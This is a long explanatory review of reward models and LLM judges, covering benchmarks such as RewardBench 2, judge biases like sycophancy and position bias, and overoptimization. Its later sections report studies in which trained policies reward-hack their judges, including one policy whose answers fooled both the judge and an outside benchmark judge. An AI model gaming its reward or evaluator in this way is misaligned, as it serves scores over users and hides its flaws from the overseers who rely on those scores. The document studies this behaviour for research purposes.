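An explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters scores higher overall than LLM judges many times its size. Compared with that model, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 12 points better at mathematics, where being able to solve the problem helps, but 18 points worse at spotting off-topic answers. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each judge and kept the better result, which helped the judges slightly, but the companies' content filters may have blocked some of the safety questions.

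The same Skywork model still led the public leaderboard when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) wrote *One Bias After Another*, and about five points separated first place from fifth. The judges in the table are several generations old, so the table's ranking of explicit models above general-purpose judges may be out of date. The rubric-guided Qwen3-8B described earlier scored 80.9%, which suggests that even a small judge can come close with better instructions.

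Malik and colleagues also trained 120 explicit reward models to see what affects the score. Combining two preference datasets worked better than using either alone, but the base model often mattered more than the data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at mathematics, beat ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models in the mathematics category. Eight of the 18 best models were trained for two passes through the data, so the usual advice to stop after one is too strict.

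### When a high score helps in practice

RewardBench 2 scores predict well how reward models perform in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, to generate 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked the best answer to each question. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

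The benchmark was far less useful for reinforcement learning. Seventeen of the reward models were each used to train the same Tülu model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows five of the runs.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
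| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Tülu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest score in the table was the best at picking answers but barely improved the policy. One that scored 23 points lower improved the policy by six points. Among reward models that matched the policy and the training prompts, scores from about 50 to 69 led to nearly the same result. A very low score, however, predicted a bad policy.

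The mismatched models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B, started from the same pretrained Llama model, use the same tokens, and differ only in their later training. Even so, all three reward models built on the Instruct version did poorly, and a weaker penalty for diverging from the reference model didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. Fein and colleagues suggest that a preference for particular models' styles could be part of the explanation.

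Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. They also compared PPO with DPO. A version of Tülu 3 8B trained with DPO on the Tülu preference data scored 60.3, and the best PPO policy scored 60.7. A well-matched reward model therefore gave almost no advantage over DPO on these tests, even though the researchers had picked the best PPO result from several settings and stages of training.

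### Testing against human votes

RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether a model can recognise correct answers, which people don't always prefer. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues used 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users, covering more than 121 languages. They also collected 32 answers to each of 2,555 questions with checkable solutions.

On the harder Arena prompts, GPT-4o as a judge agreed with the voters 67.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the best explicit reward model, Athene-RM-70B. A baseline that used only answer length reached 59.8%, which beat several reward models, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4. The same baseline averaged 46% on the questions with checkable solutions. A poor reward model can therefore score reasonably well on the Arena prompts because voters tend to prefer long answers.

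Frick and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict what people think of a trained policy. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each chose among the answers, and the researchers used each model's choices to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained copies, without knowing which was which.

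The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B scored 1216 on the Arena's scale, and the original Llama scored 1178. That lead corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine reward models produced copies that scored slightly below the original.

A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor of these results, and how well it ranked whole chatbots was almost useless. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with only 56.6% of votes on hard prompts, but its average scores put the 20 chatbots in nearly the same order as the voters did, because errors on single pairs cancel out over thousands of them. A policy learns from the single pairs, and the copy trained with this reward model was among the four that fell below the original.

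A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit weakness in any area. The correlation is imprecise because it is based on only nine reward models. DPO on a fixed set of answers also gives a policy less opportunity to exploit such weaknesses than reinforcement learning does.

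Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B also scored 75.8 on RewardBench 2, close to the leaders. A model that is good at recognising correct answers evidently isn't always good at predicting votes, so a developer has to decide which ability matters before choosing a benchmark.

### Judges that are consistently wrong

An explicit reward model scores each answer separately and gives the same text the same score every time, so neither chance nor the order of the answers can change its ranking. Developers have to check LLM judges for both effects. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tests for both in 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgements.

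The study used MT-Bench, which has expert comparisons of chatbot answers; JudgeBench, which has 350 items with objectively correct verdicts; and the original RewardBench. It measured agreement with the labels, repeated the same judgements three to five times, and presented pairs of answers in both orders.

Raw agreement includes lucky guesses, so Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for them:

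kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A judge that does no better than chance has a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge has a kappa of 1. On RewardBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels 95.6% of the time and had a kappa of 0.90. On MT-Bench, it agreed 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Every judge's kappa on MT-Bench, multiplied by 100, was between 34 and 41 points lower than its percentage agreement.

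Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. MT-Bench has three verdicts, including a tie, so chance agreement is about a third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Ties probably explain most of the rest, because the 84.9% leaves out pairs that the human experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.51 would correspond to agreement on about 67% of all pairs. The low kappa is still a useful warning, but mainly about how badly judges recognise ties.

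The choice of benchmark also changed the rankings. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench but only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, so small differences decided a judge's rank on MT-Bench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on all three benchmarks.

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, scoring 0.992 where 1 is perfect, but it was also one of the least trustworthy because it favored one position. When every pair appeared in both orders, it chose that position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder bias, choosing one position 62.5% of the time, with a repeatability of 0.988. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often.

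For example, a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable, but if the order is random, it is right only half the time. Repeating a judgement exposes random errors but not systematic ones. Norman and colleagues also ran the judges at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output, so high repeatability was nearly guaranteed. Explicit reward models are perfectly repeatable by design, so their repeatability is not evidence of accuracy either.

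Swapping the order of the answers is a better check. The typical judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 8% and 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, than on MT-Bench.

Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models might do better in ordinary use. The improvement may be small, though, because Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that more reasoning made judges only slightly more consistent. Having a judge write its own rubric first helped more, reducing reversals by 16%.

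Feng and colleagues also made the comparisons harder by taking all six answers to each question from one model, as happens in reinforcement learning. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of these cases. The judges were roughly three times as inconsistent as they were on answers from six models of very different ability. A judge that can tell a strong chatbot from a weak one may therefore still give a noisy signal during training, when it has to compare answers of similar quality.

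### An altered-response test, step by step

A judge that prefers long answers might be biased, or the long answers might be better. An altered-response test separates these explanations by changing a feature that shouldn't matter while keeping the substance the same. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of such tests, and ran it on 11 judges and seven explicit reward models.

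The test for deference to authority starts with a pair of answers that people have already compared. In a simplified example, the better answer is "0.9 is greater than 0.11" and the worse answer is the reverse. The judge or reward model first ranks the original pair.

Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrites both answers, removing any citations from the better one and adding a citation to the worse one. For example, the worse answer might now attribute its mistake to an invented book called *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. Everything else should stay the same. Because rewriting can accidentally change an answer's quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the new versions, and the researchers keep the pair only if the model still picks the answer people preferred.

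The judge or reward model then ranks the altered pair. The bias score is the share of originally correct rankings that become wrong. It excludes pairs the model ranked incorrectly at the start, since those errors could come from a lack of knowledge rather than bias. For example, an earlier Skywork reward model ranked 290 of the 380 original authority pairs correctly, and about 19 of those rankings flipped after the rewriting, for a score of 6.6%.

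Other tests change the length, formatting, confidence or emotional tone in the same way. Three of the 12 tests concern the judge's prompt (one adds a claim that 90% of people prefer the worse answer) and don't apply to reward models. The averages below are weighted by the number of pairs and cover only the nine tests run on both types.

| Model | Type | Length | Formatting | Authority | Race cue | Average of nine |
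|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 11.2% | 22.1% | 3.1% | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning judge | 22.5% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Judge | 41.2% | 22.4% | 12.9% | 29.5% | 20.8% |
| Prometheus 7B | Judge trained on evaluations | 51.2% | 53.2% | 62.5% | 30.1% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 12.5% | 22.2% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 11.4% |
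| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 15.5% | 20.4% | 3.6% | 21.1% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Explicit | 38.2% | 35.2% | 6.3% | 39.3% | 23.3% |

Neither type is clearly less biased. The best explicit models do about as well as DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, and a little worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most informative comparison is between the two systems built on Qwen3-8B. Training that model as an explicit reward model on a very large preference dataset gave about half as many flips as prompting it to act as a judge. Accuracy is a poor guide to bias, because the last two reward models in the table were both about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but one flipped twice as often as the other.

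The scores also overstate the bias of the best models, because rankings can change in both directions. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 288 correct rankings became wrong and 243 wrong ones became correct. Its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%, which could be due to chance, so much of its 11.4% score reflects general sensitivity to rewording. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, has a real bias towards the added features. Over all 12 tests, 1,087 of its correct rankings became wrong and 118 wrong ones became correct, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%.

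The tests for race and gender put a phrase such as "I am black" or "I am a woman" in front of the better answer. Explicit reward models changed their preference more often than the strongest judges, up to 55% of the time for one model. Some of this could be prejudice, but a chatbot that states its race before answering a question about decimals is also saying something false and irrelevant, which a good reward model should mark down. Adding a neutral phrase such as "I am tall" to the same answers would help separate prejudice from a penalty for false or irrelevant statements.

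Measured bias can differ greatly between ordinary pairs of answers and pairs built to test for it. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of an answer and the judge's verdict for any of their 21 judges, including Qwen 3 8B, whose verdict flipped on 41% of the length tests in JudgeBiasBench. They used one prompt and ordinary answers, whereas JudgeBiasBench deliberately made the worse answer longer. A policy could happen to produce longer but worse answers during training and learn to keep producing them.

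### Biases in strong reward models

Fein and colleagues examined five explicit reward models: three from the Skywork V2 family, including the RewardBench 2 leader, one from the Allen Institute, and an older, weaker model based on DeBERTa. The first four are recent, so their results show how far recent training has dealt with well-known problems.

The test for length bias used school mathematics questions, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180 and a padded correct one of about 480. Padding shouldn't affect whether a model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. The old DeBERTa model strongly favoured the padded answers. Several newer models disfavoured them and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

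All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores rewards a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen had the lowest error rate, favouring the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, and DeBERTa had the highest, at 63%. The Allen Institute's model did so 58% of the time, even though it is recent and has a good benchmark score.

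Scores also depended on which language model's style an answer resembled. The researchers measured how much more likely each answer was under one language model than under nine others, and compared this with its reward score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. At the top of that range, style would account for about 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers.

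Some of these biases are easy to reduce with access to a reward model's internals. Fein and colleagues computed the difference between the average hidden states of hedged and direct answers, then removed that direction from the hidden state before the final layer computed the reward. This reduced the penalty for expressing doubt, and the same method also reduced biases related to answer length and position in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point. The method failed for sycophancy because removing the reward for agreeing with users who are wrong also removed it for agreeing with users who are right.

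Neither JudgeBiasBench nor Fein and colleagues tested implicit rewards from DPO. Chen and colleagues found that an implicit reward strongly favoured long answers, which suggests that DPO has at least some of the same problems, but these benchmarks can't show whether the problems are more or less severe in DPO.

### Whose preferences the scores match

An accuracy figure pools the votes of everyone who labelled the pairs, so it can hide differences between groups. A reward model that agrees with 66% of votes might agree with all voters equally often, or it might match 78% of the votes from a majority group and 38% from a minority that casts 30% of the votes. Adding "I am a woman" to an answer doesn't reveal such a gap, because it tests how a mention of identity changes the model's score, not whether the scores match women's preferences.

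In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict what a particular person wants. They started from 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user hoped to learn. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the list and another that avoided it. Human reviewers gave the answers that covered the list about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the others about 1.5, while both kinds scored well for accuracy.

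Gemini 3 Flash was the best judge, with 72% to 76% accuracy depending on the subject, though it may have had an advantage because it wrote the answers. The explicit reward model InternLM2-7B reached 66% to 75%, slightly better than GPT-5.1. The Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2 scored 67% to 72%.

The models had no information about the user, so these figures don't measure personalisation in the usual sense. The models did better than chance partly because many people want similar things. The rejected answers were also somewhat less helpful in general, scoring 4.3 to 4.6 against 4.9 or more for the chosen answers. When Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions to the prompt, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often improved, when another model first turned those questions into a list of likely wishes. So a written rubric may be a better way than raw data to give a reward model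 information about a person.

Ma and colleagues conclude from weak evidence that their benchmark predicts the quality of trained policies. They compared only six reward models, and the rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier personalised benchmarks predicted policy quality less well.

Disagreement between people also limits how accurate a reward model can be. Feng and colleagues cite agreement between labellers of 66% in AlpacaFarm, a collection of instruction-following tasks, and 63% in MT-Bench. The limit on accuracy is usually higher than the agreement rate. If 78% of people prefer answer A on every pair, two random people agree about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), but a model that always picks A matches 78% of individual votes. If people are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 66% agreement limits accuracy to 66%. Leaving ties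 aside, 66% agreement therefore means a limit between 66% and 78%.

A judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other may therefore just be good at guessing the majority view, rather than better than people at judging. Likewise, GPT-4o's 67.7% on hard Arena prompts could be close to the best possible score or ten points below it. Finding out which would require more labels for each pair.

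Feng and colleagues also applied their test to human evaluators and found an inconsistency rate of 33% on complex tasks, higher than the rate for the best LLM judges. Graduate-level researchers took over ten minutes on average to compare two similar answers. Crowd workers who spend far less time on each pair probably produce noisier labels, and that noise affects every method that learns from them.

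### What fixed test pairs miss

A benchmark can only test for biases that its designers thought of. A test that checked only for a preference for length would have missed the penalty for wordy correct answers. Researchers have begun to build tools that search for unknown biases. These tools need access to the model or to many of its scores.

Most benchmarks also check only which answer scores higher. A reward model that scores a correct answer 0.01 above an incorrect one gets the same credit as a model that scores it 5 above, although the two would train a policy very differently. The ties category in RewardBench 2 is a partial exception.

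Published benchmark pairs become less useful for testing as developers tune their models to them. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which they take as a possible sign that those developers had tuned their models to the old version.

The most serious limit is that the test answers are fixed, while a policy keeps producing new ones. RewardBench 2 contains roughly 7,500 answers. If a reward model greatly overrates a kind of answer that appears once in 100,000 samples, the benchmark has about a 93% chance of containing no example of it. A training run that samples a million answers would produce about ten, and reinforcement learning would then make them more common. This is one reason training results can contradict a benchmark's ranking.

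## What happens when a model is trained against each signal

Training a policy against a reward signal can expose flaws that a benchmark misses, but researchers need a way to tell whether the policy is really improving. Paying people to judge its answers throughout every run would cost too much, so most controlled studies use one strong evaluator, called the gold standard, as a stand-in for the truth. Researchers label answers with the gold standard, train a weaker reward model or judge on those labels, and then train a policy against the weaker signal. They score the policy's answers with both. If the weaker signal's score keeps rising while the gold standard's score falls, the policy is reward hacking.

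### Explicit reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known version of this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained weaker "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. As a policy optimized against a proxy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N.

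They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the β in DPO. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and falls back to zero at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, the last d in the formula becomes log d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it held at 60,000. Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores.

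Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both were normally distributed, the gold score would rise by about half a point for every point gained on the proxy, and it would never fall. The proxies probably also had systematic flaws, which mattered more as the answers became less like the ones in their training data.

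The usual defence is to penalise the policy for diverging from the reference model. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy ended up closer to its starting point, but its gold score was no better than an unpenalised policy's at the same distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

More preference data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold standard, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that curve continued, another gain as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm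 fits the smallest proxy's results almost as well and would lower that figure to 150 million, which is still out of reach for human labelling.

Their theory explains why growth might be so slow. In a simplified model, each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and comparisons help only by identifying the best answer among those compared. The best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. The theory also implies that developers should let a policy's divergence grow as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N and a reweighting of answers sampled from a fixed model, so we don't yet know whether this rule holds when the policy itself is trained.

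### DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which have different loss functions. For each method they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference model. They used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

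Win rates rose and then fell, as in reinforcement learning, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted them well. With looser constraints, most policies peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model degraded almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly degraded at all. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

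The cause differs somewhat from that in RLHF, where a reward model can give a bad new answer a high score and the policy then learns to produce it. DPO never scores new answers during training, but the policy can still drift towards an answer nobody compared, as in the earlier example where labellers compared only A and B. Rafailov and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task with a single preference pair, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

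The implicit reward's accuracy also gave little warning of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, it had little or no correlation with the policy's win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weak and appeared only because larger models did better on both measures. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but did not prevent the decline.

This study can't show whether DPO degrades faster or slower than RLHF. People provided the training labels but GPT-4 judged the summaries, so part of the decline could reflect differences between human preferences and GPT-4's. But the results do show that removing the reward model doesn't remove reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to rewards from programs that check answers. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives a lucky guess the same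 reward as a sound solution.

### DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data

Developers also need to know which method gives the better policy when training stops before either fails. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared them on five preference datasets. Every run started from Tülu 2 13B, and for each dataset the same pairs were used to train either a DPO policy or a reward model for PPO. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks.

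| Preference data | DPO, average | PPO, average | DPO, safety | PPO, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless pairs | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered much more, with a gap of 6.3 points between the best and worst DPO policies in the table. PPO gained the most in coding, at 2.9 points, and lost 2.5 points on truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues also report a gain of 2.3 points on safety, but all of it comes from the Arena data, which made both policies less safe. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

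PPO's advantage in reasoning may come partly from step-by-step solutions. The PPO policies were far more likely to work through mathematics problems this way, even when the prompt contained no examples of it.

Better reward models didn't help PPO much. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a broader mix of data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone raised the average to 62.8, mostly by improving accuracy in school mathematics from 53% to 58%.

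Later work has also not found PPO or DPO clearly better. The best PPO policy in the RewardBench 2 study beat its DPO counterpart by 0.4 points, and in Shi and colleagues' small experiments, which method did better depended on whether the policy or the reward model had less capacity. These comparisons used policies of at most 13 billion parameters, on tasks that mostly take a single answer, so they offer little guidance on much larger models or on agents that act over many steps.

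### Why accuracy alone does not make a good training signal

A reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how good the policy trained against it will be, partly because accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers a policy is likely to give.

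For example, a policy might give each of three answers a third of the time, and two reward models might score answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The first model ranks every answer correctly but gives extreme scores only to answers this policy almost never produces. The second ranks one of the three pairs in the wrong order.

| Answer | True reward | Accurate model, narrow spread | Less accurate model, wide spread |
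|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Middling | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Bad | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each step changes the log of an answer's weight by the step size times the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. With a step size of 1, one step of training against the accurate model raises the good answer's probability from 33% to 34%, and one step against the less accurate model raises it to 45%. The average true reward rises from zero to 0.02 with the accurate model and to 0.13 with the less accurate one.

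With enough steps, the policy would learn to give the good answer under either reward model. But if the second model had given its top score to the bad answer, the policy would have learned to give that answer just as quickly, because a wide spread of scores speeds up learning whichever answer scores highest.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to one over the cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. Training against a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's usual answers but similar scores to another's. This may partly explain why reward models in the RewardBench 2 study worked poorly with a policy they weren't built for.

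In one experiment, Pythia 2.8B was trained against several reward signals, with ArmoRM as the gold standard. The signals were ArmoRM itself, a version that kept ArmoRM's ranking but squeezed the scores closer together, and five ordinary reward models that correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed version than with less accurate models, even though the squeezed version ranked every pair correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the ordinary reward models raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

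After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in gold score was 0.83. Combining variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94, while accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain. These figures are illustrations more than estimates, because they come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow. Accuracy became more important later in training, because in long runs with an imperfect reward model the gold score levelled off sooner and could fall. For best-of-N, which only selects the top answer, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

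A developer could try to widen a narrow spread by multiplying all the scores, but that would enlarge the extreme ones too. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, compares several answers to the same prompt and divides their scores by the spread within that group. This should partly correct for a narrow spread, although Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO.

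### LLM judges with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of training against LLM judges. Its gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. This model scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores.

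They trained two kinds of judge. The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning and scores (distillation), and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold standard's.

Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps, with each judge's probability-weighted average score as the reward. The reasoning judges needed as many GPUs as the policy did, and a full run took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs.

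Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked the reward. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores rose at first and then collapsed. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the collapse. A penalty for diverging from the original policy didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested with that judge and the Llama policy.

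When a model was trained against the 4- or 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, its gold-standard scores rose throughout training, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Tests on fixed answers would not have predicted this. The table shows how well several judges agreed with the gold standard on 738 held-out examples. The scores are Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

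| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled from short reasoning | 79.9 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |

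The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but training against the two judges had opposite outcomes. A judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it scores the unusual answers that a policy finds late in training.

Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing the gold standard's reasoning, led to the same hacking as non-reasoning judges. The length of the reasoning also mattered. The judge trained on short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, did badly, one averaging 200 did better, and the successful 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 982. Policies trained against a reasoning judge of only 1.7 billion parameters still got worse in the end, though less severely than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart.

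### When the gold standard is fooled

The rising scores overstate how well reasoning judges work. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them followed a pattern that earned high scores from the judge without serving the user. The gold standard also scored these answers highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this behaviour.

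The pattern also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The two Qwen policies didn't do as well there. Training against a judge that compared answers in pairs gave similar results. When that judge reasoned, the Llama policy scored close to OpenAI's o3 on Arena-Hard, again by manipulating the benchmark's judge.

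Liu and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a distilled reasoning judge can match its gold standard's judgments very closely. It doesn't show that the judge is a better measure of what people want, and the judge may overlook the same flaws as the gold standard. The non-reasoning judges failed more safely in one respect, because the gold standard's scores fell and revealed the hacking. With the reasoning judges, the judge's and the gold standard's scores rose together, and the hacking was found only by reading the answers.

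Researchers who define the truth as one model's score can't use that score to detect that the model has been fooled. A developer who trains against a judge and then checks the result with the model used to train that judge has the same problem. GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest that switching to another company's model isn't enough to fix it.

Liu and colleagues didn't test an explicit reward model with a single-number output layer. Their non-reasoning judges resemble one in producing a graded score without writing anything first, but they were trained on scores on a scale instead of preference pairs. Gao and colleagues' results give good reason to expect an explicit reward model to fail in a similar way. Whether it would fail sooner or later than a non-reasoning judge of the same size isn't yet known.

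### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics might help close the gap, because a list of specific requirements seems harder to game than a general request for quality. They improve accuracy on fixed answers. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model compare the chosen and rejected responses in a pair, quote the passages that distinguish them, and turn those differences into a short rubric. They keep the rubric only if a judge using it picks the response that people chose.

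A 14-billion-parameter rubric system, trained on 3,000 examples for the rubric writer and another 3,000 for the judge, averaged 88.3% on three benchmarks. The best explicit reward model in the comparison averaged 81.4%, though it scored higher on RewardBench (95.1% to 92.8%). The rubric system's overall lead came mostly from the hardest part of RM-Bench, where it scored 83.4% and the explicit model scored 44.8%.

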